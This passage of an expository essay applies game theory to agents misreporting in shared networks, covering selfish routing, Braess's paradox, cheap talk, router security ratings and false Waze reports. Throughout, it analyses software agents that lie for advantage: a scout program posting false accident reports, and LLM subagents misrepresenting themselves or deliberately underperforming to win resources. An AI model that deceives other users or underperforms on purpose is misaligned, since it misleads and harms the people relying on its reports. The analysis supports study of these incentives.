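# Incentives to misreport when AI agents share information in a common network

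## Selfish routing and the value of shared traffic information

Travellers who share a road network do better when they know which roads are blocked, and much of what each knows comes from the others. Navigation apps, traffic bulletins and connected vehicles all depend on pooling such observations. But travellers also compete for road space, so a driver who knows that a road is clear may well prefer that nobody else finds out. Software agents have the same incentive. Here, an agent is a program that observes, reports and chooses on behalf of an owner. It may steer a car, send data over a shared link or queue jobs on a shared computer. A report is a message to other agents, or to a platform, about the state of the network or about the sender itself. A misreport is a report that differs from what the sender believes and that the sender chooses because it is advantageous.

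Whether misreporting pays depends on how the other agents would respond to accurate information. The theory of selfish routing gives an answer, at least for simple networks. It was developed for road traffic but applies to programs as well as people, because it assumes only that each traveller takes its own quickest route and ignores the delay it causes others.

### How selfish traffic divides

A network is congested when the time to cross a link rises with the traffic on that link. The usual model gives every link a travel-time function. In the simplest version, this function is linear, with a fixed time for the empty road plus an amount proportional to the load. Drivers choose routes based on travel times, and their choices change those times, so a planner cannot forecast traffic by assuming that everyone takes the road that is quickest when empty.

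In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), Wardrop considered two ways traffic might divide over alternative routes. In the first, journey times are equal on all the routes in use, and no unused route would be quicker for a single vehicle. In the second, the average journey time is minimal. He thought the first was more likely in practice, because traffic should settle into a state where no driver can shorten his journey by switching routes. This state is called the equilibrium flow, or Wardrop equilibrium.

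An equilibrium flow is a special case of a Nash equilibrium, which in game theory is a set of choices, one for each participant, such that nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. On a road network, the two are the same when each traveller is a negligible part of the traffic. In a Nash equilibrium, each choice only has to be the best reply to what the others are doing. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the others do, which is a much stronger and rarer property. If honesty is an agent's dominant strategy, the agent does not need to guess whether the other agents are honest too.

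When drivers choose routes selfishly, the routes in use end up with equal travel times, but the average time may not be the lowest possible because each driver ignores the slight delay they cause everyone else on the road. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, write the total travel time added by one more unit of traffic as ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x), where ℓ(x) is the travel time at load x and ℓ′(x) is the rate at which that time rises with load. A selfish driver counts only ℓ(x). If drivers counted both terms, their equilibrium would minimize average travel time.

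The price of anarchy measures the harm from selfish routing as the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Suppose two roads join the same two towns. One always takes an hour. The other takes an hour if every driver uses it, half an hour if half of them do, and so on in proportion. Selfish drivers all take the second road because it is never slower than the first, so every trip takes an hour. If half of them moved to the first road, their trips would still take an hour, but the other drivers' trips would take 30 minutes. The average would fall to 45 minutes, the lowest possible, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy is never higher than this in a network where each road's travel time is a straight-line function of its traffic, however many roads and destinations the network has.

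Their proof builds up the best flow in two stages. The first stage routes half of the traffic by halving the equilibrium flow on each road. When travel times are straight-line functions of traffic, this is the best way to route that half, and its total travel time is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. The second stage adds the other half. At the halved flow, one more driver adds travel time (their own plus the delay to others) equal to a driver's travel time at equilibrium, and this amount does not fall as traffic grows. The second half of the traffic therefore adds at least half of the equilibrium total. Together, the two stages give the best flow a total of at least three quarters of the equilibrium total, so the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the best. In the two-town network both minimums are met exactly, so it reaches this limit.

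The 4/3 bound depends on travel time rising in a straight line with traffic. If travel time stays low until a road is nearly full and then rises sharply, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. For such roads, Roughgarden and Tardos show instead that selfish traffic never spends more time in total than twice as much traffic would spend under ideal routing. Even where the 4/3 bound holds, it should not be read as a typical figure. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports a computed price of anarchy for the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case in transport research. It was exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour, rose above 1 in moderate traffic, and fell back towards 1 when the roads were very full. This pattern does not hold for every network, since the same paper contains a three-link network in which selfish routing is wasteful at every level of traffic.

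When drivers route selfishly, a new road can also make everyone's journey longer. Dietrich Braess published the standard example in 1968, and it was translated into English in *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005). Six units of traffic travel between two points by two routes. Each route has one link that takes 10 minutes for every unit of traffic on it and another that takes 50 minutes plus one per unit. With three units on each route, the journey takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. Then a connecting road opens, which takes 10 minutes plus one per unit and lets drivers combine the two links that are quick when lightly used. The first driver to try this new route needs 70 minutes. Others follow and those two links slow down, until two units use each of the three routes and every journey takes 92 minutes. No driver can then save time by switching back alone. According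 to *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), the paradox is not rare under realistic assumptions and has been observed in New York, Boston and Seoul.

Braess and colleagues note that the drivers who would abandon the 83-minute arrangement are those who know the travel times on the links. This knowledge lets a selfish driver spoil a good arrangement, which affects how much a truthful traffic report is worth.

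### Two roads and an accident

A small example makes it possible to put numbers on that. Drivers travel from one place to another by road A or road B. The total amount of traffic is 1, and x is the share that takes A. Travel times in minutes are:

- road A when clear: 10 + 20x
- road A after an accident: 50 + 20x
- road B, always: 20 + 20(1 − x)

Accidents happen on one day in five. All drivers know this probability and these functions, but they may not know the state of A today.

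When everyone knows that A is clear, traffic settles where 10 + 20x = 20 + 20(1 − x), which gives x = 0.75 and 25 minutes on either road. Neither road is a dominant choice, because A is quicker if fewer than three quarters of the drivers take it and B is quicker if more do. When everyone knows that there is an accident on A, B is a dominant strategy because it takes at most 40 minutes and A takes at least 50. All drivers then take B and need 40 minutes. The average over clear and accident days is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 40 = 28 minutes.

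If nobody knows the state of A, drivers choose a road based on A's expected time, which is 0.8(10 + 20x) + 0.2(50 + 20x) = 18 + 20x. This equals the time on B when x = 0.55, and both roads then take 29 minutes on average. At that level of traffic, A takes 21 minutes on a clear day and 61 after an accident.

A planner who knew the state of A and could assign every driver a route would do a little better than either. On a clear day, the best share of drivers on A is 0.625, at which one more driver would add the same total travel time on either road. Drivers on A then need 22.5 minutes and drivers on B 27.5, an average of 24.375. Selfish drivers would not keep to this split, since anyone on B could save nearly five minutes by moving to A. After an accident, the planner would still send one driver in eight on A, a 52.5-minute trip, to relieve the crowding on B.

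| | Share on A, clear day | Average time, clear day | Share on A, accident day | Average time, accident day | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the state of A | 0.55 | 24.6 | 0.55 | 46.6 | 29 |
| Everybody knows it | 0.75 | 25 | 0 | 40 | 28 |
| Planner assigns the routes | 0.625 | 24.375 | 0.125 | 39.375 | 27.375 |

The price of anarchy is small here, about 1.03 on a clear day. It is more surprising that truthfully telling every driver about a forty-minute delay saves them only one minute on average.

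The table shows how the rest of the benefit is lost. On accident days the news saves the average driver 6.6 minutes. On clear days it adds 0.4 minutes, because drivers who hear that A is clear crowd onto it until it is no quicker than B. The split without the news, 0.55, happens to be closer to the planner's 0.625 than the split with it, 0.75. Weighted by how often each kind of day occurs, the average saving is 0.2 × 6.6 − 0.8 × 0.4, or exactly one minute. *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (2024) describes the same effect in general terms. Drivers with full information may congest the clear roads, when they would be better off as a group if some took a longer route.

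Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, prove that in some networks, telling everybody the full truth produces the same average travel time as telling nobody anything. This holds when travel times are straight-line functions of traffic, the state of the network changes only the fixed part of a travel time, and every route carries some traffic with or without the news. The two-road example meets all of these conditions except the last, because A empties after an accident.

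Let c be the fixed time on A, which is 10 minutes on a clear day and 50 after an accident. As long as both roads carry traffic, the equilibrium time is (c + 40)/2. Because this is linear in c, its average is 29 minutes whether drivers learn c each morning or know only its mean of 18. When c = 50, however, A empties and the trip takes 40 minutes, not the 45 given by the formula, which would require a negative number of drivers on A. Those five minutes, saved on one day in five, account for the entire one-minute reduction in the average. If the accident had added 30 minutes or less to the trip on A, honest public news would not have changed the average.

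The value of traffic information also depends on how many drivers receive it. Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016), in *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, analysed nearly the same set-up, with two parallel roads and accidents only on the nominally shorter one. Some drivers learn the day's conditions, while the rest know only the probability of an accident. They found that the informed drivers have an advantage until their share reaches a threshold. The average outcome for all drivers stops improving at or before that threshold, and once it does, giving accurate information to more drivers either has no effect or makes the average worse.

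Both thresholds appear in the two-road example. A single driver who knows the state of A, while nobody else does, takes A at 21 minutes on clear days and B at 29 minutes after an accident, an average of 22.6. This advantage shrinks as more drivers learn the news and disappears when three quarters of them know, at which point everyone averages 28 minutes. The average over all drivers is lowest, at 27.4 minutes, when exactly half of them know. That is close to the planner's 27.375, so a platform has a defensible reason to withhold some of what it knows. In Liu and colleagues' model, unlike in this example, an accident makes the road more sensitive to load, and uninformed drivers also gain when others learn the news. Here the uninformed stay at 29 minutes until more than two thirds of the drivers know.

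### The scout, and why the question concerns AI agents

The news about road A now comes from a scout, the one agent that sees the state of the road before the others. The scout posts a single public report, "clear" or "accident", which every driver reads before setting out, and then makes the journey itself. Its own choice of road has too small an effect to change travel times, so it can influence the traffic only through the report.

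If the scout always reports honestly and the other drivers believe it, everyone, including the scout, averages 28 minutes (the middle row of the table). Without a report, the other drivers average 29 minutes, so the scout's honesty saves each of them one minute on average. But the scout loses by being honest, because it would average 22.6 minutes if it kept the information to itself, and it would do even better with a false report that emptied road A on a clear day. In work that Liu and colleagues review, Arnott and co-authors found in 1991 that perfect information reduces congestion, while inaccurate information can increase costs.

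Self-driving vehicles brought this problem into AI research. Road traffic is one of two opening cases in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a navigation app could move a whole population of drivers to something better than the usual uncoordinated equilibrium while remaining incentive-compatible, meaning that taking part is in each driver's own interest. They also ask whether anyone could distribute the video feeds of smart vehicles well, with fair prices, privacy safeguards and the right incentives. They note that much of the research on machine cooperation deals with agents that share a single goal. A car's software, by contrast, works for the car's owner, and they want more research on such mixed motives, where trust and deception become problems.

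Researchers have since placed learning agents in the networks studied in selfish-routing theory. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), agents estimate a bound on the price of anarchy as they learn, and each agent can give some weight to the others' losses. In a traffic network with Braess's paradox, this improved the result for every agent and for the group. The method changes the agents' objectives and uses their actual losses, so false reports do not arise. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) describes a routing game in which 18 agents built on large language models repeatedly choose between routes, with and without Braess's extra road. The design copies a laboratory experiment with 18 human subjects, so the two groups can be compared on the same network.

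More capable programs may not resolve the scout's dilemma. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists unequal information among the main sources of risk when many AI agents interact. It says that agents sometimes fail to share what they know because the channel is too narrow or the time too short, and sometimes for strategic reasons, because information is an asset that a selfish agent has reason to guard, or because the agent has reason to deceive agents that act for other people. Hammond and colleagues expect the limits of the channel to matter less as systems become more capable, and strategic reasons to matter more. A faster data link would bring the scout's report to the other drivers sooner, but it would not change the scout's incentive to misreport. However, because others can in principle read a program's code, Hammond and colleagues think software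 agents may be able to disclose private information on agreed conditions, or let others verify it, in ways that human drivers cannot.

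## What counts as misreporting, and when it pays

A traffic report can mislead drivers without anyone lying, if the camera is faulty or the sender leaves out something important. A better camera would fix the first problem, but it wouldn't stop a scout that knows road A is clear from posting "accident" anyway. The definition of a misreport must therefore cover only cases caused by the sender's incentives.

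### Lies, errors and silence

An agent misreports when it departs from its own beliefs for gain in what it sends. A program's belief can be taken as the estimate it uses to make its own choices. For example, a scout that posts "accident" for road A and then takes that road publishes one estimate and acts on another.

An honest error is not misreporting. If a camera mistakes a parked lorry for a crash, the scout posts a false report, but it also avoids road A and loses time like everyone else. Misreports are all biased towards saving the sender time, and there is no particular reason to expect the same bias in errors. This bias can be visible in a long record of reports, but not in a single one.

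Poor calibration is harder to tell from lying. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose a scout announces a 90% chance of an accident on many mornings, and accidents happen on 60% of them. The scout may be overconfident, or it may be exaggerating to clear the road, and its record would look the same either way. Telling the two apart would require knowing its internal estimate or seeing which road it takes itself.

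A scout that stays silent does not misreport, though it may have the same motive as one that lies. Economists usually study silence and lying in separate models. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most of the theory falls into two groups. In the first, which began with Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, information is verifiable, so agents can withhold it but cannot lie. The second deals with cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. *Module 4*, Jiang's (2025) lecture slides on how company managers communicate with investors, treats the two as opposite extremes, with an infinite cost of lying in the first and zero cost in the second.

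Selective truth falls between silence and lying. A scout might correctly report a stalled van on road A but leave out that the van is on the verge and blocks nobody. Every statement matches the scout's beliefs, so this is not a misreport as defined here, although it misleads drivers as much as a lie would. The distinction matters because an audit that compares each report with the facts would catch a lie but miss this omission.

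### What an agent can lie about

The scout reports on the state of the network, which other agents can in principle check by going to look. Agents also report on themselves, such as where they are going or how urgent the trip is, and others can't check those reports by looking at the road. When the planner divides traffic on a clear day, drivers on A need 22.5 minutes and drivers on B need 27.5. If the planner gives A to those in the greatest hurry, a driver who isn't in a hurry can save five minutes by falsely claiming to have a hospital appointment.

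Similar problems arise among agents built on large language models. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider a supervisor agent that hands out subtasks and combines the answers. Each subordinate has its own limited context window, so it has seen things the supervisor has not. If its goals differ from the supervisor's, it may gain by misrepresenting itself before it receives the task, which economists call adverse selection. Rauba and colleagues also suggest that an agent might deliberately underperform to get access to resources. On a shared computer, that would amount to a false report about the agent's needs.

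An agent can also lie about how reliable others are. Suppose the scout honestly reports an accident, and a rival, without saying anything about the road, persuades the other drivers that the scout's reports are worthless. Those drivers then split as they would without any news, with 55% on road A, and the rival takes B in 29 minutes instead of 40.

### What the scout gains

The scout gains most by lying about the road to drivers who believe the report. If it posts "accident" on a clear day, all the other drivers take B, which then takes 40 minutes, and the scout drives alone on A in 10 minutes instead of 25. After an accident, a false "clear" sends three quarters of the drivers to A, where the trip takes 65 minutes. The scout takes B and arrives in 25 minutes instead of 40. The other drivers average 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 25 = 55 minutes.

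| Minutes | Scout, clear day | Others, clear day | Scout, accident day | Others, accident day | Scout, all days | Others, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report, believed | 25 | 25 | 40 | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| No report | 21 | 24.6 | 29 | 46.6 | 22.6 | 29 |
| False report, believed | 10 | 40 | 25 | 55 | 13 | 43 |

Either lie saves the scout 15 minutes and adds 15 minutes to the average driver's trip. If there are a thousand other drivers on the road, they lose 250 hours in total. The scout's program is doing what its owner wants, so the lie doesn't require a fault in the program. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each AI agent with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge.

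The scout also gains by staying silent, though less than by lying, so a rule against false reports would not be enough to make it share what it knows.

Proof would not change this either. In the standard models of verifiable information, silence tends to break down. The seller with the best goods proves their quality, buyers then think less of sellers who prove nothing, the next-best seller therefore has reason to offer proof too, and so on. Suppose the scout can attach a photograph that cannot be faked. Proving that A is clear would raise the scout's travel time from 21 minutes to 25, and proving that there has been an accident would raise it from 29 to 40. The scout therefore withholds the photograph in both cases, so drivers learn nothing from its silence and it never comes under the pressure to disclose that sellers face.

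### Why careful drivers ignore the scout

The 13-minute average in the table holds only if drivers keep believing a scout that always lies. These drivers would hear of an accident on four days out of five, even though they know that accidents happen on only one day in five. Drivers who reason correctly about the scout's motive ignore the scout from the start, and one can prove that none of its messages would then be informative.

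Let p be the chance of an accident that drivers infer from a report. Setting the expected times on the two roads equal gives x = 0.75 − p for the share who take A, until A empties at p = 0.75. Up to that point, the scout's best time is:

- on a clear day, by road A: 10 + 20x = 25 − 20p
- after an accident, by road B: 40 − 20x = 25 + 20p

On a clear day the scout gains from sending whichever message most suggests an accident, and after an accident it gains from sending whichever message least suggests one. If two messages in use led to different traffic, the more alarming one would come only from scouts that had seen a clear road, so drivers who heard it should infer p = 0. The more reassuring one would come only from scouts that had seen an accident, so drivers who heard it should infer p = 1. This contradicts the assumption that the first message was the more alarming one. All messages in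 use must therefore lead to the same traffic. Since the inferred chances must average one in five, p is 0.2 after every message, and drivers behave as if they had heard nothing.

Rewording the reports does not help, because the argument concerns what drivers infer from them. Drivers cannot recover the truth by assuming the opposite of what the scout reports, because a scout that expected this would mislead them by reporting accurately. Lying only some of the time does not help either, because the scout would choose randomly only between messages that served it equally well.

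Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. Their example is a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claims. They add in a footnote that the speaker's preference may even run against the truth, which is no worse for the listener. The scout has such a preference, because it wants drivers to believe there is an accident exactly when there is none.

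A babbling equilibrium, in which listeners ignore everything they are told, always exists, even between friends. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd where the speaker has no reason to lie, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In the scout's case, however, babbling is the only equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course in game theory, notes that this is true of every zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, but not of all games with opposed preferences. The two-road example is not quite zero-sum, because on a clear day the scout and the average driver would both gain if the share on A fell from 0.75 to the planner's 0.625. This small common interest does not help, because each driver who learned that A was clear would still take it.

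### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that drivers know the scout's motive. In practice, they may think that many scouts tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Suppose that nine scouts in ten do so, the tenth lies whenever it benefits, and drivers cannot tell which kind they are hearing. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an accident is then 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, after an "accident" report and under 3% after a "clear" report. Drivers now change their routes in response to reports, so a scout can again gain by lying. The lying scout averages 14.0 minutes and an honest one 27.3.

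The drivers gain nothing from these mostly honest reports. A report shortens their average trip only if it empties road A, and a 69% warning does not, so they still average 29 minutes. The other drivers save time only if more than 12 in 13 scouts are honest. When half or fewer are honest, the liars can make the reports completely uninformative, and drivers ignore them all.

In the proof, the scout can also choose its road after seeing how traffic responds. A delivery van with a stop on road A has to take A. It benefits when A is empty, whatever the weather, so it reports "accident" every day, and drivers who know about the stop ignore it. But if some scouts are honest and the rest have stops on A, a "clear" report becomes fully credible, because only an honest scout would send it. Jiang describes a similar result by Morgan and Stocken, in which stock analysts whose incentives may or may not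 match those of investors can credibly report bad news but not good news. A sender with no journey to make, such as a roadside sensor, does equally well with either message, so it can report honestly.

A scout might also care about the other drivers, as the learning agents of Gemp and colleagues can. Suppose the scout adds w times the average driver's travel time to its own. On either kind of day, a believed lie shortens the scout's trip by 15 minutes and lengthens the average driver's by 15. Full honesty is therefore stable only when w is at least 1, meaning the scout counts a minute of the average driver's time at least as heavily as a minute of its own. When w is below 0.4, the proof above still holds and no information reaches the drivers.

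The remaining assumption is that the scout and the drivers never meet again. If the scout instead posts every morning, the obvious penalty for misreporting is for drivers to stop believing it. This would not deter the scout, because it travels faster when drivers ignore it than when it is honest and they believe it.

The threat is stronger if drivers take turns as scout, because each then depends on the others' honesty. If a lie ends the sharing for good, the liar loses up to a minute on each later journey, so it takes more than fifteen journeys to lose what it gained. Even then, somebody has to notice the lie. After a false "clear", three quarters of the drivers run into the accident, but after a false "accident" they all take road B, and only the scout sees that A was empty. Fines for false reports would have the same problem unless someone checked the road.

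Repeated contact can still help agents share information when their interests are closer. *Dynamics of strategic information transmission in social networks* (Foerster, 2019) studies agents who disagree about the best action and talk repeatedly with their neighbours. It gives a sufficient condition for them to share all their information even when they look ahead to the consequences.

### Partly shared interests

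Most agents that share a network have interests that only partly align. A warehouse operator may want lorries to leave a little earlier than their drivers would, but not at midnight. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard theory of such cases. In its model, an informed sender passes a costless message to a receiver, whose action affects them both.

In the simplest version, the state m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses an action y and loses (y − m)², so it wants to match the state. The sender loses (y − m − b)², so it wants the action to be higher than the state by b, its bias. Both know b. The sender will not always report the exact state, because if the receiver believed its reports, it would gain by adding b to each one. If the receiver discounted the reports to correct for this, the sender would raise them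 by the amount of the discount.

Vague messages can be credible where exact ones are not. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains m, and the receiver acts on the midpoint. Farrell and Rabin explain why this works: when the receiver can only come to believe one of a few things, the available exaggerations may be too large to be tempting. At each boundary between intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the message for the interval above. As Jiang derives, this gives

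aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4b

where a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on are the boundaries. Each interval is therefore longer than the one before by 4b. The largest possible number of intervals is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. When b is 1/4 or more, N is 1 and the sender conveys nothing.

Suppose the warehouse knows the delay on a road, which can be from 0 to 60 minutes, and wants drivers to allow three minutes more than the true delay. The bias is 3/60, or 1/20, which permits three intervals of 0 to 8, 8 to 28 and 28 to 60 minutes. Drivers who hear "short", "medium" or "long" allow 4, 18 or 44 minutes. A warehouse that sees an 8-minute delay wants them to allow 11, and since 4 and 18 are equally far from 11, it gains nothing by saying "medium" instead of "short". The message for long delays is the vaguest because the warehouse is tempted to overstate. The drivers' typical (root-mean-square)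 error falls from 17.3 minutes with no message to 7.6. If the warehouse wanted to add 15 minutes or more, its messages would be useless.

This vagueness also hurts the sender. The sender's average loss equals the receiver's plus b², so before it learns the delay, the warehouse would prefer to commit to exact honesty if it could. Senders with a small bias would therefore use a device that let them commit to the truth, but the scout would refuse it because it does better when nobody learns anything.

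Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that these interval equilibria exist, but the theorem holds, and they supplied a correct proof. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports laboratory experiments in which subjects passed on less information as their preferences diverged, and average payoffs were close to those predicted for the most informative equilibrium. But senders revealed more of the truth than the theory allows. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. A program tuned to minimize one owner's travel time may not show the same restraint.

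### Who tells the truth to whom

With many agents, whether one is honest with another depends on who else is talking. *Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013) extends the theory to a group in which everyone has some information and everyone acts. Each agent sees one noisy signal, either 0 or 1, and a 1 is more likely when the state is higher. The agents then exchange messages and act. Agent i wants every agent's action to equal the state plus agent i's bias, bᵢ.

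When messages are private, agent i can be truthful with agent j only if

|bᵢ − bⱼ| ≤ 1 / (2(kⱼ + 3))

where kⱼ is the number of agents who tell j the truth, including i. A single false message shifts j's action by 1/(kⱼ + 3). If this shift is more than twice the difference in bias, it carries j's action past the point that i wanted and leaves i worse off than honesty would. The more j already knows, the smaller the shift, and a small push in the preferred direction is always welcome to the liar. With a difference in bias of 1/20, for example, j can have up to seven truthful informants, but an eighth would have reason to lie.

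Agents have more reason to mislead an agent that already has many truthful sources. Suppose two delivery fleets, one with 12 vehicles and the other with 4, have biases that differ by 1/20, and vehicles are always honest within their own fleet. Each vehicle in the small fleet has three truthful colleagues, so it can hear the truth from four vehicles in the large fleet before reaching the limit of seven truthful sources. Each vehicle in the large fleet already has eleven truthful colleagues, so nobody in the small fleet is honest with it. Galeotti and colleagues prove that, in general, members of small groups have more reason to mislead large groups than the reverse.

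When a sender broadcasts, a lie reaches friends as well as rivals, so the sender compares its own bias with a weighted average of the audience's biases, in which poorly informed listeners count for more. For two groups of equal size, public messages do better than private ones when the conflict is moderate, because a lie to the other group would also mislead the sender's own. When the conflict is severe, senders stop telling the truth publicly, and private messages do better because members of each group can still be honest with one another. Extra informants can also make a broadcast more honest. If a listener whose bias is far from the sender's hears the truth from someone else, the sender has less influence over that listener and may become willing to tell the whole audience the truth.

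Who receives the truthful messages also matters. In a five-agent example from Galeotti and colleagues, three truthful messages to three different agents leave everyone better off than four to the same agent, because an agent's first piece of news is worth more to it than its fourth.

These results apply best to agents that want each other to act similarly, such as vehicles that need compatible estimates of demand. The model leaves out crowding, where an agent loses because another has made the same good choice. Crowding is the scout's only reason to lie in the two-road example, so closer agreement about the state of the road would not make the scout honest.

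### Routers that rate each other

Seaton, Hounsinou and colleagues reintroduce crowding and let agents report on each other in *Competitive Information Provision Among Internet Routing Nodes*. They study a proposed form of the internet in which users choose the path their data takes based on what routers publish about one another's security. Each router benefits from attracting traffic, so it has an incentive to publish unfavorable reports about its competitor.

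In the model, one unit of traffic divides between two paths, each with its own router. The delay on a path equals the share of traffic that uses it. Path i is secure with probability qᵢ, and traffic on an insecure path incurs an extra cost cᵢ. Each router knows whether its rival's path is secure and publishes a report on it. By assumption, a router always reports an insecure rival truthfully. When the rival is secure, the router calls it secure with probability p and raises a false alarm otherwise. Traffic takes the path with the lower expected cost, given these probabilities.

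Seaton and colleagues prove that if the expected cost of an incident, c(1 − q), is at most 1, which is the largest possible delay, each router has a dominant strategy. If c is below 1, the router is truthful. Over a range of higher costs, its best choice is

p = (1 − c(1 − q)) / q

For a path that is secure with probability 0.8 and has an incident cost of 2, this gives p = (1 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.75, so the router labels a secure rival secure 75% of the time. The rival gets an "insecure" label on 40% of days, and half of those labels are false alarms. The label therefore implies an expected cost of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is just enough to drive all the traffic away from the rival when the other path is labelled secure. More frequent false alarms would make the label too weak to do this, while with fewer the router would miss chances to divert traffic.

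If both paths have these values and both routers are honest, each gets half of the traffic on average. If one starts raising false alarms, its share rises to 56%. If both do, each is back to half, but the users are worse off. Their average penalty, counting delay and security together, is 0.74 when both routers are honest and 0.90 when both follow their dominant strategy.

With no reports, the cost would also be 0.90. The strategic reports help traffic avoid insecure paths, which cuts the average security cost from 0.40 to 0.16. But they crowd traffic onto one path when both are safe, which raises the average delay from 0.50 to 0.74 and cancels the benefit. Seaton and colleagues prove that more truthful reporting never raises the total cost in their model, and that the routers' equilibrium reports never leave traffic worse off than no information would. They contrast this with related models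 in which extra information can do harm.

The guarantee depends on the routers' ability to commit. Each router fixes its rate of false alarms in advance and users know it, an arrangement economists call Bayesian persuasion. As Wolitzky points out, a sender in a cheap-talk game cannot commit to a disclosure policy. Without commitment, a router would label every secure rival "insecure" to attract more traffic, so users would learn nothing from the label.

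## How people have manipulated Waze and Google Maps

For more than a decade, anyone with a phone has been able to use Waze and Google Maps to tell other drivers that a road is slow or blocked, and people who wanted an emptier road have sometimes sent false reports. Most of the senders in the cases below are people, but two university teams used programs that imitated drivers. Their experiments help explain why some false reports work and others fail.

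### What the apps collect

Both services rely heavily on data that drivers' phones send automatically. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang et al., 2016) explains that each app takes periodic GPS readings from phones and uses them to estimate traffic speed on each street. In a 2020 statement quoted by Digital Trends, Google listed this anonymized location data and contributions from users among its sources.

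Waze makes more use of its users' contributions than Google Maps does. Users can report an accident, a hazard, a closed road or a police car, and can add a note or a photograph. Google bought Waze in 2013 and shows some of these reports on Google Maps too. Faking a speed reading takes more effort than filing a false report, which takes a few taps, because it requires a phone that moves slowly along the road or a program that imitates one.

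A Waze report stays on the map for a limited time. Nearby drivers can thank the sender or tap "Not there". According to Waze's current help page *Report police sightings*, the display time depends on how many users react, and each "Not there" shortens it. In a Waze forum thread, *Police speed camera vans reports dropping off*, one user estimated that a mobile-camera report lasts about 20 minutes if nobody endorses it. Another complained that this was far too short for rural New Zealand, where few users pass.

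Waze users earn points for driving with the app and for reporting, and Waze has promised that reports from users at higher levels "get greater influence". Each report shows the sender's username. Waze advises users to post no more than about once a minute and blocks those it suspects of excessive reporting for 24 hours the first time, 7 days the second and 30 days the third. A user who reported one false accident each morning would stay well below the advised maximum.

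### Residents who wanted quieter streets

In late 2014, residents of Los Angeles County complained that Waze was sending drivers off Interstate 405 and down their streets. The freeway carried about 379,000 cars a day, so a small fraction of its traffic could overwhelm a side street. Android Authority's *Residents put up fake reports on Waze to divert traffic* (2014) reported that residents logged fake accidents to keep drivers away. Google responded that Waze automatically removes a report if several other users drive through the area.

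The evidence that residents did this is weak. Gizmodo's *Is It Really Possible To Trick Waze* attributed the story to the celebrity news site TMZ, which gave no specifics, and Gizmodo's reporter found no resident who could confirm it. The city's transportation chief, Seleta Reynolds, did confirm that homeowners had complained about the traffic.

Julie Mossler, a Waze spokesperson, told Gizmodo that the trick would fail. Most of Waze's data comes from phones whose owners report nothing, so the company could see whether a street was really slow. Its algorithm gives more weight to reports from long-standing users than to those from newcomers. A phone also counts only if it moves with the traffic, so residents would have to drive around the block and add to the congestion. If ten homeowners reported an incident, she said, the next ten drivers to pass would negate it.

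Mossler added that Waze stops sending drivers down a street once it becomes congested. This does little to help residents, because under selfish routing drivers keep taking the side street until it is no quicker than the freeway.

*Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze at war* (Hendrix, 2016) describes a better-documented case in Takoma Park, Maryland. A long road repair sent several hundred extra cars an hour past Timothy Connor's house. The official detour was several blocks away, but Waze and other apps had found a shortcut along his street. Every rush hour, Connor falsely reported a wreck, speed trap or other blockage there. After two weeks, Waze removed him from the app.

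Like the delivery van with a stop on road A, Connor wanted the map to show the same report whatever the state of the road, though he had no journey to shorten. Even without knowing his motive, Waze could have detected that one account was reporting trouble on the same street every rush hour while other phones moved along it normally.

Other residents worked with neighbours to file matching reports and make them more credible, according to a passage from the same newspaper story quoted in *Waze Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2016). Mossler repeated the company's defence in the story, predicting that the next ten drivers to pass would contradict any invented accident. A commenter on Schneier's post objected that if Waze steers drivers around a false closure, nobody arrives to report that the road is open.

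The objection raises the same problem as the scout's false "accident", which leaves no witnesses on road A. The problem arises only if the report changes drivers' routes, and it turned out to be doubtful that typed accident reports do.

Some Los Angeles residents complained to the city about traffic on side streets, and the dispute lasted for years. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 226* collects news stories from 2017 and 2018 about a plan to block one Sherman Oaks street at rush hour and a city council vote on ways to curb the traffic.

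### Police markers

A false accident report helps a resident only if drivers take another route, but a police marker can help without diverting anyone, because drivers who see it slow down.

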